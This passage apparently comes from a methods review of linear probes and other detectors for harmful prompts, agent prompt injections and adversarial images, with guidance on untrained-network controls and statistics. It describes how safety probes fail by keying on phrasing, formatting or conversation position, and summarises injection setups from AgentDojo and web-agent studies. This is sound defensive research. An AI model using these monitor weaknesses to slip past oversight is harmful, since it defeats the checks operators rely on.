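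The tests described earlier give some evidence for this. A linear probe on a fully randomised GPT-2 predicted parts of speech far better than always guessing the most common one, and many latents in sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers responded to single tokens.

### Trained or random embeddings

An "untrained transformer" can mean a model whose weights are all random or one with random layers on top of trained embeddings. These controls test different claims, so a paper needs to specify which one it used.

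In trained embeddings, words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. A probe that learns to flag "bomb" will therefore also score "explosive" higher, even if that word never appeared in its training data. With random embeddings, the two vectors are unrelated, so the probe can learn about a word only from examples that contain it. The difference between the two controls should therefore be small on data similar to the training data and larger on data with different vocabulary.

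In an invented example, a probe's AUROC on a new data set is 0.90 with the trained model, 0.85 with random layers and trained embeddings, and 0.65 with everything random. Training contributed 0.25, but 0.20 came from the embeddings alone. An experimenter who ran only the fully random control might credit the whole 0.25 to the model's understanding of the request.

### Harmful requests on familiar and new data

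Wang and colleagues tested probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using seven public collections of harmful prompts and four of ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that here counted words and short phrases, scored between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95. Because these prompts are so easy to classify, a trained model has little room to show an advantage.

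They then trained probes on one harmful collection together with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and tested them on collections the probes had not seen:

| Test collection | Kind of prompt | Accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Ordinary | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0.0–30.5% |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 0.4–43.4% |

Each test collection contains only one kind of prompt, so the accuracies on HarmBench and AdvBench are detection rates at the probe's default threshold. The paper gives no AUROC, and a badly placed threshold could cause such low rates even if the probe ranked harmful prompts above ordinary ones. The threshold was not the only problem for at least one probe, on Gemma-3-27B, which did worse than flagging prompts at random because it flagged 16.5 percent of HarmBench prompts and 20.8 percent of ordinary Dolly prompts.

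One likely cause is the form of the prompts. The two harmful training collections are mostly questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly instructions. A probe could therefore learn to classify questions as harmful and instructions as harmless.

To test what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in four collections of prompts with harmless content, keeping the sentence structure and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts wrongly flagged 63 to 92 percent of the rewrites as harmful.

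When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of rewrites from two of the collections, accuracy rose to between 82.7 and 100 percent, so the phrasing had caused most of the false alarms. Vocabulary mattered too. The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of the safe prompts in the XSTest test set, which use alarming words in harmless requests such as "How to kill a Python process".

The rewrites are imperfect controls because GPT-4o was instructed to choose substitutes that sound or look like the original words, so some rewrites are odd phrases that a probe might flag for their oddness. More importantly, the test shows what these probes used, not everything the hidden states contain. Little in the training data penalized the probes for relying on the phrasing of harmful prompts. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5 to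 100 percent of the time.

The closest thing the paper has to an untrained control is its comparison of layers. On familiar data, probes on the first layer already reached 94.2 to 97.9 percent accuracy, compared with 99.6 to 99.9 percent in the middle of the model. Separating these collections therefore takes very little processing, though the first layer still receives trained embeddings. On AdvBench, probes on the middle layers had detection rates 8 to 14 percentage points higher than those on the first. Deeper layers may help on new data, but without false alarm rates for each layer, we can't rule out that the gain comes from a shift in scores.

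*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is strong evidence that the probes depended on those words. The remaining text still separated the two classes, but in the direction opposite to the one the probes had learned, so reversing the scores would have given an AUROC above 0.90.

### Results that favour hidden states

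Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Wang and colleagues, but two later papers address parts of their argument. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, which pairs its safe prompts with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos tested each probe on a type of prompt absent from its training data. Across four models, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, reached 0.728.

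On another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640, so the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90 percent of unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19 to 34 percent of toxic OR-Bench prompts. They still ranked these prompts better than chance, which supports the idea that part of the collapse in Wang and colleagues' tests came from the threshold.

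However, the XSTest result doesn't show that the transformer's layers cause the probes' advantage. The text classifier had to learn what character sequences indicate from a few hundred prompts, whereas the probes used a model that had already learned word meanings from a large amount of text. A classifier using only the model's trained embeddings might have part of the same advantage.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested probes on prompts from 13 benchmarks, each time leaving one benchmark out of the training data. This method follows *When Benchmarks Lie*, where, according to David and Fomin, it gave AUROCs 0.08 to 0.16 lower than ordinary cross-validation did. Their probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench without seeing it in training. Wang and colleagues' probes on the instruction-tuned version of this model had caught only 7.5 or 29 percent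 of HarmBench prompts. The two experiments differ in training data, layers and measure, but the signal doesn't always vanish on new data.

David and Fomin mainly studied whether a short instruction added after the user's message helps a probe. On Llama, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised average AUROC by 0.038. Asking it to choose between the meaningless labels A and B raised AUROC by 0.036, while adding an irrelevant sentence changed it by −0.001. The user messages were the same in all three cases, and a random transformer cannot follow an instruction, so it should show no such pattern. This is some of the better evidence that training contributes to these probes, although the effect is small and David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

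Other papers find that probes perform well for their cost:

- Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared monitors that judge a model's complete responses. Probes reached AUROCs of 0.965 to 0.982, and specialised language models that read the text reached 0.995 and 0.996, at a much higher computing cost. While a response was still being written, the best probe caught 91.3 percent of harmful responses and raised false alarms on 1.7 percent of safe ones. The best text monitor caught 94.8 percent, with false alarms on 5.8 percent.
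- *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) used a small neural network to read the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. Its F1 score on the BeaverTails data set was 82.7 percent, compared with 84.4 and 86.7 percent for two separate safety models with about 7 billion parameters each.
- *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports that probe accuracy rose from 76 percent in early layers to 93 percent in later ones, and attributes this to the richer meaning that later layers encode.

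The first two results show that probes are useful, but a trained language model used as a text monitor cannot replace an untrained control. The rise with depth in *NeuroBreak* is more relevant, since a random transformer has no obvious way to make harm easier to detect in deeper layers. Running the same probes on the layers of a random transformer would test this.

### Matched harmless cases for prompt injection

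Kale and Vishwanath studied six open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent working in banking, office, Slack and travel applications. Their probes read the hidden state just before the agent acts. In the standard evaluation, the positive cases are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negative cases are other moments in the same attacked conversations. The two kinds of moment also differ in timing and in how much text the agent has just read.

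To measure this shortcut, they fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as the step number and the number of messages so far, and three give the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. This baseline reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. With only the four position numbers, it reached 0.80 to 0.86.

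The idea came from Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), who tested an agent that reads web pages as screenshots in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. Their probe separated pages with malicious banners from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. It detected banners of meaningless text equally well, and it couldn't tell the malicious banners from the meaningless ones (AUROC 0.489). It was somewhat better at telling malicious banners from harmless instructions (0.718), so it may have picked up some meaning, but each comparison used only 20 test conversations. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.492, near chance as expected, so a detector can pass the label control and still rely on a shortcut.

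Kale and Vishwanath built five versions of the same moment in the same task:

| Case | What the agent has just read | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | An attacker's request in a formatted block | Yes |
| Plain-text attack | The same request without the formatting | Yes |
| Clean twin | The same material with no injection | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The same formatted block around a harmless notice | No |
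| Harmless instruction | An ordinary request to a human reader | No |

If a probe flags the clean twin, it is responding to the point in the conversation, and if it flags the look-alike, it is responding to the formatting. For four of the models, the twins were checked by inserting the injection into the clean conversation. The result matched the attacked conversation exactly in 85 to 89 percent of pairs.

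They then added negative examples (look-alikes and clean conversations, including the twins) and positive examples (plain-text attacks) to the training data. In applications seen during training and at the default threshold, false alarms fell by an amount that depended on the model, from 41–80 percent to 4–27 percent on the injection-free twins and from 92–98 percent to 3–16 percent on look-alikes. The classifier was the same and only the training data had changed, so the hidden states must already have contained the information the probe needed to tell most of these cases apart.

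Adding matched twins to the training data reduced false alarms more than adding other clean data. In a separate comparison, twins cut the median false alarm rate on twins from 57 to 22 percent, while the same number of clean moments from other positions cut it only to 45 percent. The benefit carried over only partly to formatting that the training twins did not use. The retrained probes still flagged 49 percent of harmless notices in two other attack formats, down from 92 percent.

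Kale and Vishwanath also trained a text-only filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output. The table gives medians over the six models, with flag rates at the default threshold:

| Applications | Detector | AUROC, attack against twin | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Probe, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 97% |
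| Seen | Probe, matched data | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 96% |
| Seen | Text filter, matched data | 0.99 | 8% | 4% | 85% |
| New | Probe, standard data | 0.91 | 39% | 81% | 89% |
| New | Probe, matched data | 0.92 | 6% | 10% | 58% |
| New | Text filter, matched data | 0.99 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The text filter ranked the real attacks at least as well as the probe did, so detecting them doesn't require a language model's features. In seen applications, reused details such as the attacker's bank account number may have helped both detectors. The probe was better at ranking plain-text attacks above their twins, with an AUROC of 0.98 in seen applications and 0.85 in new ones, compared with 0.95 and 0.78 for the text filter. Plain-text attacks lack the distinctive formatting, so they are a better place to look for learned features.

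The probe's threshold also carried over better to new applications. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the probe caught a median 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent in seen applications and 82 percent in new ones. The text filter caught 100 percent in seen applications and 38 percent in new ones. But when Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold on each new application's normal traffic, the text filter caught 87 percent and the probe caught 74 percent.

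### How to run the missing control

An untrained control for either paper needs no new attacks and no training beyond the probes:

1. Feed the saved prompts or conversations to random transformers with the same architecture, tokeniser and chat format. A random model cannot work as an agent, so it has to read the conversations that the trained model produced.
2. Build several networks with every weight random, and several with random layers and the trained embeddings. Report the two groups separately.
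3. Record the same layers at the same token as the original detector. Also record the average hidden state over the prompt or the latest tool output, for both trained and random models.
4. Standardise the features, refit the probe and choose the layer separately for each network.
5. On the same splits, run word counts, the length and position numbers, and a probe on the average trained embedding, with no transformer layers at all.
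6. Test on new collections that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, and on matched harmless cases. Report AUROC as well as detection and false alarm rates.

The averages in step 3 matter most for long conversations. A trained model moves relevant information to the token where it will produce its next word, while a random transformer dilutes each word among thousands of others. A gap in probe performance between the two models at the last token might therefore reflect only where the information is. If the gap disappears when the probe uses the average over the tool output, the random model's activations also contained the information.

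Papers should also report the scale of the random weights, since it determines how evenly attention spreads. If the weights have standard deviation s and the hidden state has d dimensions, the attention scores in the first layer have a standard deviation of about ds². With s = 0.02, this is 0.3 for d = 768, and a token whose score is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.4 times the typical attention weight. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1.6, and such a token gets about five times the typical attention weight. The larger model therefore behaves less like a plain word count, although it is also untrained.

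XSTest would be a good place to start, because Tsatsos has already found a clear difference there between probes, which score about 0.9, and a text-only classifier, which scores 0.73. If probes on random layers with trained embeddings also scored about 0.9, the probes' advantage would come mainly from word meanings. If they scored close to 0.73, most of the advantage would come from the trained layers.

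## Comparing the scores and reading the result

Once the controls have run, the experimenter has an AUROC for the attacked model, one for the input-only baseline, and several for each kind of control network. The experimenter then works out which differences between these scores are larger than chance would explain and which claims those differences support.

### The trained–untrained gap

The gap is the AUROC of the attacked model minus the mean AUROC of n untrained controls:

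G = A_attacked − (A₁ + … + Aₙ)/n

Chance affects it through the test images and through the random weights. The bootstrap, which draws new test sets from the existing one, estimates the effect of the images:

1. From N original test images, draw N at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Each time an image comes up, include both its clean version and its adversarial copy.
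3. Compute the AUROC of every network on this same draw, with the readouts fixed, and then the gap.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the gaps is the interval.

Each clean image has to be drawn together with its adversarial copies because their scores are related. An image that scores high when clean usually scores high after an attack too. This shared variation partly cancels in the AUROC, so drawing clean and adversarial images separately tends to make the interval too wide. An interval that is too narrow is more dangerous, and it usually results when the test set contains five attacked copies of each image and the experimenter draws copies instead of images.

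The same problem arises in other fields. *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs* (2026) draws whole source publications, because photographs from one publication share lighting and camera. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) draws whole questions with all their paraphrases. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, standard errors that allow for related items can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. A sample one-ninth the size would give a standard error three times as large.

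The bootstrap above treats the untrained networks as fixed. If their AUROCs have a standard deviation of s, the total standard error is roughly

SE(G) ≈ √(SE_images² + s²/n)

With SE_images = 0.01 and s = 0.03, the standard error is 0.020 for three untrained networks and 0.012 for twenty. When there are only a few networks, adding seeds therefore reduces the standard error more than adding images does.

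*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) reports such gaps for REVE and BIOT, two networks trained on large collections of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. Zare compared each network with randomly initialised copies, using the same inputs, data splits and readout. The table gives AUROCs, and its last column shows the best result from hand-designed features, the counterpart of an input-only baseline.

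| Task | Network | Trained | Random | Gap | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not | REVE | 0.793 | 0.691 | +0.102 | 0.739 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.767 | 0.574 | +0.193 | 0.671 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.633 | +0.054 | 0.671 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.835 | +0.001 | 0.835 |
| Normal, mild impairment or dementia | REVE | 0.570 | 0.667 | −0.097 | 0.736 |

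The gap for REVE ranges from +0.193 to −0.097 across tasks, so the gap on one task doesn't reliably predict the gap on another. The two BIOT gaps are also uncertain. Their 95 percent intervals, −0.029 to 0.151 and −0.046 to 0.060, both include zero and don't account for variation between random networks, because Zare used only one seed for BIOT.

The size of a gap also depends on the control. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on hidden states from a language model's written reasoning. The probes predicted whether the model would answer correctly if the researchers copied a state into a run without reasoning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.836. A control with one random label for each position in the text scored 0.615, and a control that shuffled the real labels among states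 at the same position scored 0.552. The gap is 0.221 or 0.284, depending on the control. For one weak probe on another model, the gap even changed sign, from −0.021 to +0.042. Freshly initialised and shuffled networks can likewise give different gaps for the same detector, so a paper needs to name the control it subtracted.

### Ranking the trained network among untrained ones

A rank test avoids assumptions about how the scores of untrained networks are distributed. If training makes no difference, the attacked model is just one more network among n + 1 and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Let b be the number of untrained networks that score at least as high as it does. The one-sided p-value is

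p = (b + 1)/(n + 1)

With n untrained networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 untrained networks, and if there are only 19, all of them must score lower than the trained one. With 39, the p-value is still 0.05 if one untrained network scores higher.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that using b/n instead produces too many false positives. With three untrained networks, b/n is zero whenever the trained network ranks first, which happens a quarter of the time by chance. With 20 untrained networks and a threshold of 0.05, b/n gives a false positive rate of 2/21, or 9.5 percent.

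An experimenter who would also report an unusually low score needs a two-sided test. *Surrogate time series*, which applies the same ranking to artificial data series, gives a minimum of 39 controls for this test. It also advises against counting how many standard deviations separate the real result from the controls, because that assumes a normal distribution. With only three controls, the estimate of the standard deviation is also very unreliable.

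Published controls often use very few seeds. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), a study of how networks represent shared features, uses three for each architecture. With three seeds, a rank test could not give a p-value below 0.25. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for readable features in single dimensions of language models, uses one seed for each of three models. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the random ones 0.60 to 0.68. These differences are large, but one seed per model cannot show how much random networks vary. If training made no difference, the trained version would still score higher in all three models one time in eight.

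Ranking the attacked model among independently trained networks would test the attacked-model claim, but 19 more training runs may take too much compute. The crossed design needs far fewer. In it, the experimenter attacks every network and tests every network's features on every attack. Four networks can be paired with four sets of adversarial images in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and only one of these, the true pairing, matches every network with its own attack. The p-value is the share of the 24 pairings whose mean AUROC is at least as high as that of the true pairing, so it can't be lower than 1/24, or about 0.042. The count includes the true pairing because, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains, the test is not exact without it.

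A low p-value does not mean a large gap. If 19 untrained networks score between 0.930 and 0.934 and the attacked model scores 0.936, p is 0.05, but training has added only about 0.004. Papers should report both the gap and the rank.

### How many test images are enough

The standard error of a detection rate r measured on m adversarial images is √(r(1 − r)/m). *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* uses adversarial test sets of 100 images, so a detection rate of 95 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly lie between 89 and 98 percent. Reducing the standard error to half a point at that rate would take 1,900 images.

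Comparing two detectors on the same images can be more precise than comparing them on different images, depending on how often the detectors disagree. Suppose one catches 95 of 100 attacks and the other catches 91. If only the better detector catches five of the attacks and only the other catches one, the difference of four points has a standard error of 2.4 points. If those counts are nine and five, the standard error is 3.7 points. The difference could be due to chance in either case, but a reader needs the counts of disagreements as well as the detection rates to calculate the standard error.

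Estimating a false alarm rate takes even more images because false alarms are rare. A detector that flags 2 percent of clean images in the long run will flag none in a sample of 100 about 13 percent of the time.

### Why "share of the signal explained" misleads

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.97 on the attacked model and 0.93 on untrained networks. Chance is 0.5, so the detector's margin above chance on untrained networks is (0.93 − 0.5)/(0.97 − 0.5), or 91 percent, of its margin on the attacked model. This ratio does not establish that 91 percent of the signal has nothing to do with training.

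That percentage depends on the choice of scale. An alternative is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average clean and average adversarial score in units of their standard deviation. If both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, the difference between a random adversarial score and a random clean one has mean d′σ and standard deviation √2·σ. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

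AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), and d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives the full proof. An AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to a d′ of 2.66, and 0.93 to a d′ of 2.09. On this scale, the untrained networks recover 78 percent.

Other reasonable scales give other answers:

| Measure | Attacked model | Untrained networks | Share recovered |
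|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC above chance | 0.47 | 0.43 | 91% |
| d′ | 2.66 | 2.09 | 78% |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms, above chance | 62% | 40% | 64% |
| d′ squared | 7.07 | 4.36 | 62% |

The detection rates assume normal scores with equal spread. The square of d′ is a meaningful measure because it grows in proportion to the number of independent clues, as in the earlier example of extra energy in fine detail. By that measure, the untrained networks have the equivalent of 62 percent as many clues as the attacked model. The attacked model ranks 3 percent of pairs wrongly, compared with 7 percent for the untrained networks, so one could equally say that training removes more than half of the errors.

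None of these is the true share. Even on a fixed scale, a ratio of scores cannot show that the trained network's signal contains the untrained network's, because the two detectors may succeed on different images. Reporting both scores and the gap between them is better.

The d′ scale also has limits. Attacks often spread the scores out as well as raising them, and *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) notes that several competing versions of d′ exist for groups with unequal spread. For normal scores, the formula above then gives the distance between the averages divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations, but this value no longer determines the detection rate at a given false alarm rate. The AUROC needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out, so it should always appear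 alongside d′.

### When both scores are close to 1

When the trained and untrained networks both reach an AUROC of 1, d′ is infinite for both and the gap between their AUROCs is zero, whatever each network contributes. This happened when Lorenz and colleagues used a random forest to detect generated images. The remedy is to make the task hard enough that the scores fall below 1 and can differ.

**Smaller perturbations.** The experimenter can lower the perturbation limit until the untrained networks score between about 0.7 and 0.85 in a pilot run, then check that the attack still fools the model often enough to be worth detecting. Plotting AUROC against perturbation size is better because it allows a comparison that does not depend on the scale of the score. If the attacked model's features reach an AUROC of 0.90 at 2/255 and untrained features reach it only at 4/255, training has halved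 the perturbation size required for that AUROC.

A simpler readout, such as logistic regression instead of a random forest, can also reveal a gap between the trained and untrained networks' scores, but the conclusion then applies only to simple readouts.

Comparing detection rates at a low false alarm rate helps because detectors with nearly equal AUROCs can still differ there. If clean and adversarial scores are normally distributed with equal spread, AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.990 correspond to detection rates of 71 and 58 percent at a 0.1 percent false alarm rate. Measuring this takes many clean images, since 10,000 would give about ten false alarms, but clean images are usually easy to find.

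An experimenter who tries many perturbation sizes, readouts and thresholds will find a gap somewhere by chance. The experimenter should therefore either choose the combination in the pilot run, on images that the final test does not use, or report every combination tried.

### Four patterns of results

The AUROCs in this table are invented. Suppose that only differences larger than 0.01 exceed the margin of error, and that each experiment used at least 19 untrained networks and several independently trained ones.

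| Pattern | Pixels | Untrained | Independently trained | Attacked | Claims that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | Separability |
| Both trained networks higher | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.92 | Separability, learned-feature |
| Only the attacked network higher | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.92 | All three |
| Untrained highest | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.86 | Separability |

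**If all the scores are equal**, the detector works, but its score is no evidence for learned features or for anything particular to the attacked model. The experimenter first has to show that the scores are equal, and the lack of a statistically significant gap is not enough. Zare's result for BIOT on Alzheimer's disease looks like a perfect tie, but its interval includes a gap of 0.06 in favour of training.

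To claim that two scores are equal, the experimenter needs to choose in advance a margin below which a gap would not matter. If the margin is 0.02, the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap should lie entirely between −0.02 and 0.02, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* builds on a method that combines such margins with two checks. One compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and the other uses cases with a known difference. For a detector, the first check could compare two groups of untrained networks, and the second could run the pipeline on a task that needs training, such as classifying images with a simple readout.

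If the scores pass these checks, the next tests are a smaller perturbation, where a gap may still appear, and matched noise.

**Both trained networks score higher than untrained ones.** Training on these images produces features that reveal the attack, and the attacked model's own features add at most about 0.01. The attacked-model claim therefore fails for this attack, if the scores are also about equal on images that do not fool the independently trained networks. The next control to run is a network trained on random labels, to separate features of the classes from image statistics.

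The pixel score also matters. If the pixels had also scored 0.92, the trained features would still beat random ones, but nobody would need them to detect the attack. Zare's seizure task is close to this case. Trained REVE beat random REVE by 0.102, but it beat the strongest handcrafted features by only 0.054, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.112. Under Zare's rules, a network must clearly beat the best handcrafted features before its advantage over random weights counts, and none of the six tasks in the study passed every requirement. Checking handcrafted features first suits a claim that a trained network is worth using. For the narrower claim that training contributed to the signal, the relevant comparison is with random weights, and the handcrafted features show whether that contribution has any practical value.

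**Only the attacked network scores higher.** The attacked-model claim predicts this pattern. The result is also consistent with the learned-feature claim, but only for features of this particular network, since training a similar one gave almost no advantage. Separate classifiers often learn similar features, so such a sharp difference would be surprising, and the experimenter should look for a mundane cause first. The permuted copy of the attacked model can reveal some faults in the code. The crossed design can show whether the attacked network provides better features for every attack.

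Another possible cause is the selection of images. If the test set contains only clean images that the attacked model classified correctly and attacks that fooled it, a detector can do well by recognising the model's mistakes, which no other network makes in exactly the same way. To test this, the experimenter can run the detector on clean images that the model gets wrong. If it flags them as often as the adversarial images, it detects errors in general rather than attacks.

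**If the untrained network scores highest**, training made the signal harder to read. This is plausible because training a classifier can remove fine detail that does not help identify the object. The untrained network also beats the pixel baseline, so its architecture probably helps the readout. The learned-feature claim fails for this detector, although a different layer or readout might reverse the result.

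Zare found a reversal of this kind in the task with three diagnoses. Random REVE scored higher than trained REVE in all three runs, by 0.092 to 0.102, but the runs reused the same recordings, so they are not independent confirmation. Zare does not identify the cause. Handcrafted features beat both versions, so neither was a good choice for that task.

If the detector scores higher on the untrained network than on the trained one, the experimenter should first repeat the tests for faults on both networks, since bad scaling in the trained network or a leak that favours the untrained one could produce this result. Comparing the scores layer by layer would then show where the trained network loses the signal. The rank test must be two-sided because the experimenter did not predict the direction of the difference.

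### Two objections

If a detector works, the source of its signal doesn't matter for the attacks and data in the test, so a paper that claims only separability does not need an untrained control. The source matters when something changes, such as the classifier. If random features are enough, the operator can keep one random network for detection and replace the classifier without refitting the detector on the new model's features.

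The source of a detector's signal also suggests which attacks it will miss. A detector that relies on how much an attack changes the pixels should miss attacks that change them very little, as Moitra and colleagues' input-only detector did with minimal attacks. A detector that relies on a mismatch with the predicted class might catch those attacks but miss others. If the signal comes from how the files were saved, it will disappear when the detector is in use.

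Two detectors can have the same AUROC and rely on different signals, so an untrained-network control that matches the trained network's AUROC does not show that both detectors use the same signal. An equal score removes the argument that the detector could not have done so well without learned features, but the trained features may still contain some learned signal. Comparing the detectors image by image can narrow the possibilities.

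Detectors with similar overall scores can still give different verdicts on individual inputs. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran the same probes on the same language models with different batch sizes and numerical precision. At the twentieth generated token, accuracy changed by 0.31 points on average and AUROC by 0.05 points, but 2.76 percent of the individual verdicts changed. Two separately built detectors could differ far more. If each misses five of 100 attacks, both have a detection rate of 95 percent, whether they miss the same five or have no misses in common.

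The correlation between the two detectors' scores across images is a useful measure. It has to be computed separately for clean and adversarial images, because any two good detectors give higher scores to adversarial ones. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, and normally distributed scores of equal variance, two detectors with AUROCs of 0.95 have an overall correlation of about 0.57 even if their scores are uncorrelated within each group.

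Image content can also create a correlation, for example if both detectors give high scores to photographs of grass. Correlating the changes in score from each clean image to its adversarial copy removes much of this effect. If the changes from a trained and an untrained network correlate about as strongly as those from two untrained networks, the detectors probably respond to much the same signal.

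A combined-feature test can show whether the trained network adds anything. The experimenter fits a small readout, such as logistic regression, to the scores of both detectors and compares its AUROC with that of each detector alone. Suppose each detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and the scores are again normal with equal spread. The best combination reaches 0.965 if the two scores are uncorrelated within each group, but only 0.906 if their within-group correlation is 0.9.

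Combining two detectors can improve the score by averaging out noise, even when both use the same signal, so this test also needs a control: a combination of two untrained networks. If a trained and an untrained network together reach 0.96 and two untrained networks reach 0.92, the trained network contributes something that another random network does not. An experimenter could then look at the attacks that only the trained network's detector catches. They could also run the same comparison on the full sets of features, but more inputs make overfitting more likely.

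### A reporting checklist

*Excess Separability* (2026), reviewing research on probes, concludes that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control. It requires both a shuffled-label control and the strongest classifier that surface differences allow. For an adversarial example detector, a reader needs the following:

- **Claim:** whether the paper argues for separability, learned features or features of the attacked model.
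- **Attacks:** the method, the perturbation limits, how often the saved images fool each trained network, and whether failed attacks count as adversarial.
- **Control networks:** the initialisation, the treatment of normalisation layers, the number of seeds, and the score of every network as well as the mean.
- **Fitting:** the layers, readouts and settings tried for each network, and the data used to choose among them.
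- **Scores:** AUROCs for pixels, untrained, independently trained and attacked networks, with clean images and matched noise as separate comparisons.
- **Detection rates:** the false alarm rate on test images and the number of clean and adversarial images behind each figure.
- **Gap:** its interval, the unit of resampling, and whether the interval includes variation between seeds.
- **Rank test:** the p-value, the number of untrained networks, and whether the test is one-sided or two-sided.
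- **Ties:** the margin for calling two scores equal, and when the experimenter chose it.
- **Ceilings:** results for every perturbation size and readout tried, including those where all networks scored close to 1.
- **Shared signal:** score correlations within clean and adversarial images, and the combined-feature result, if the paper argues that two networks use the same signal.
- **Raw results:** the score of every test image on every network, with a label that links each adversarial copy to its original, so that others can repeat the calculations.
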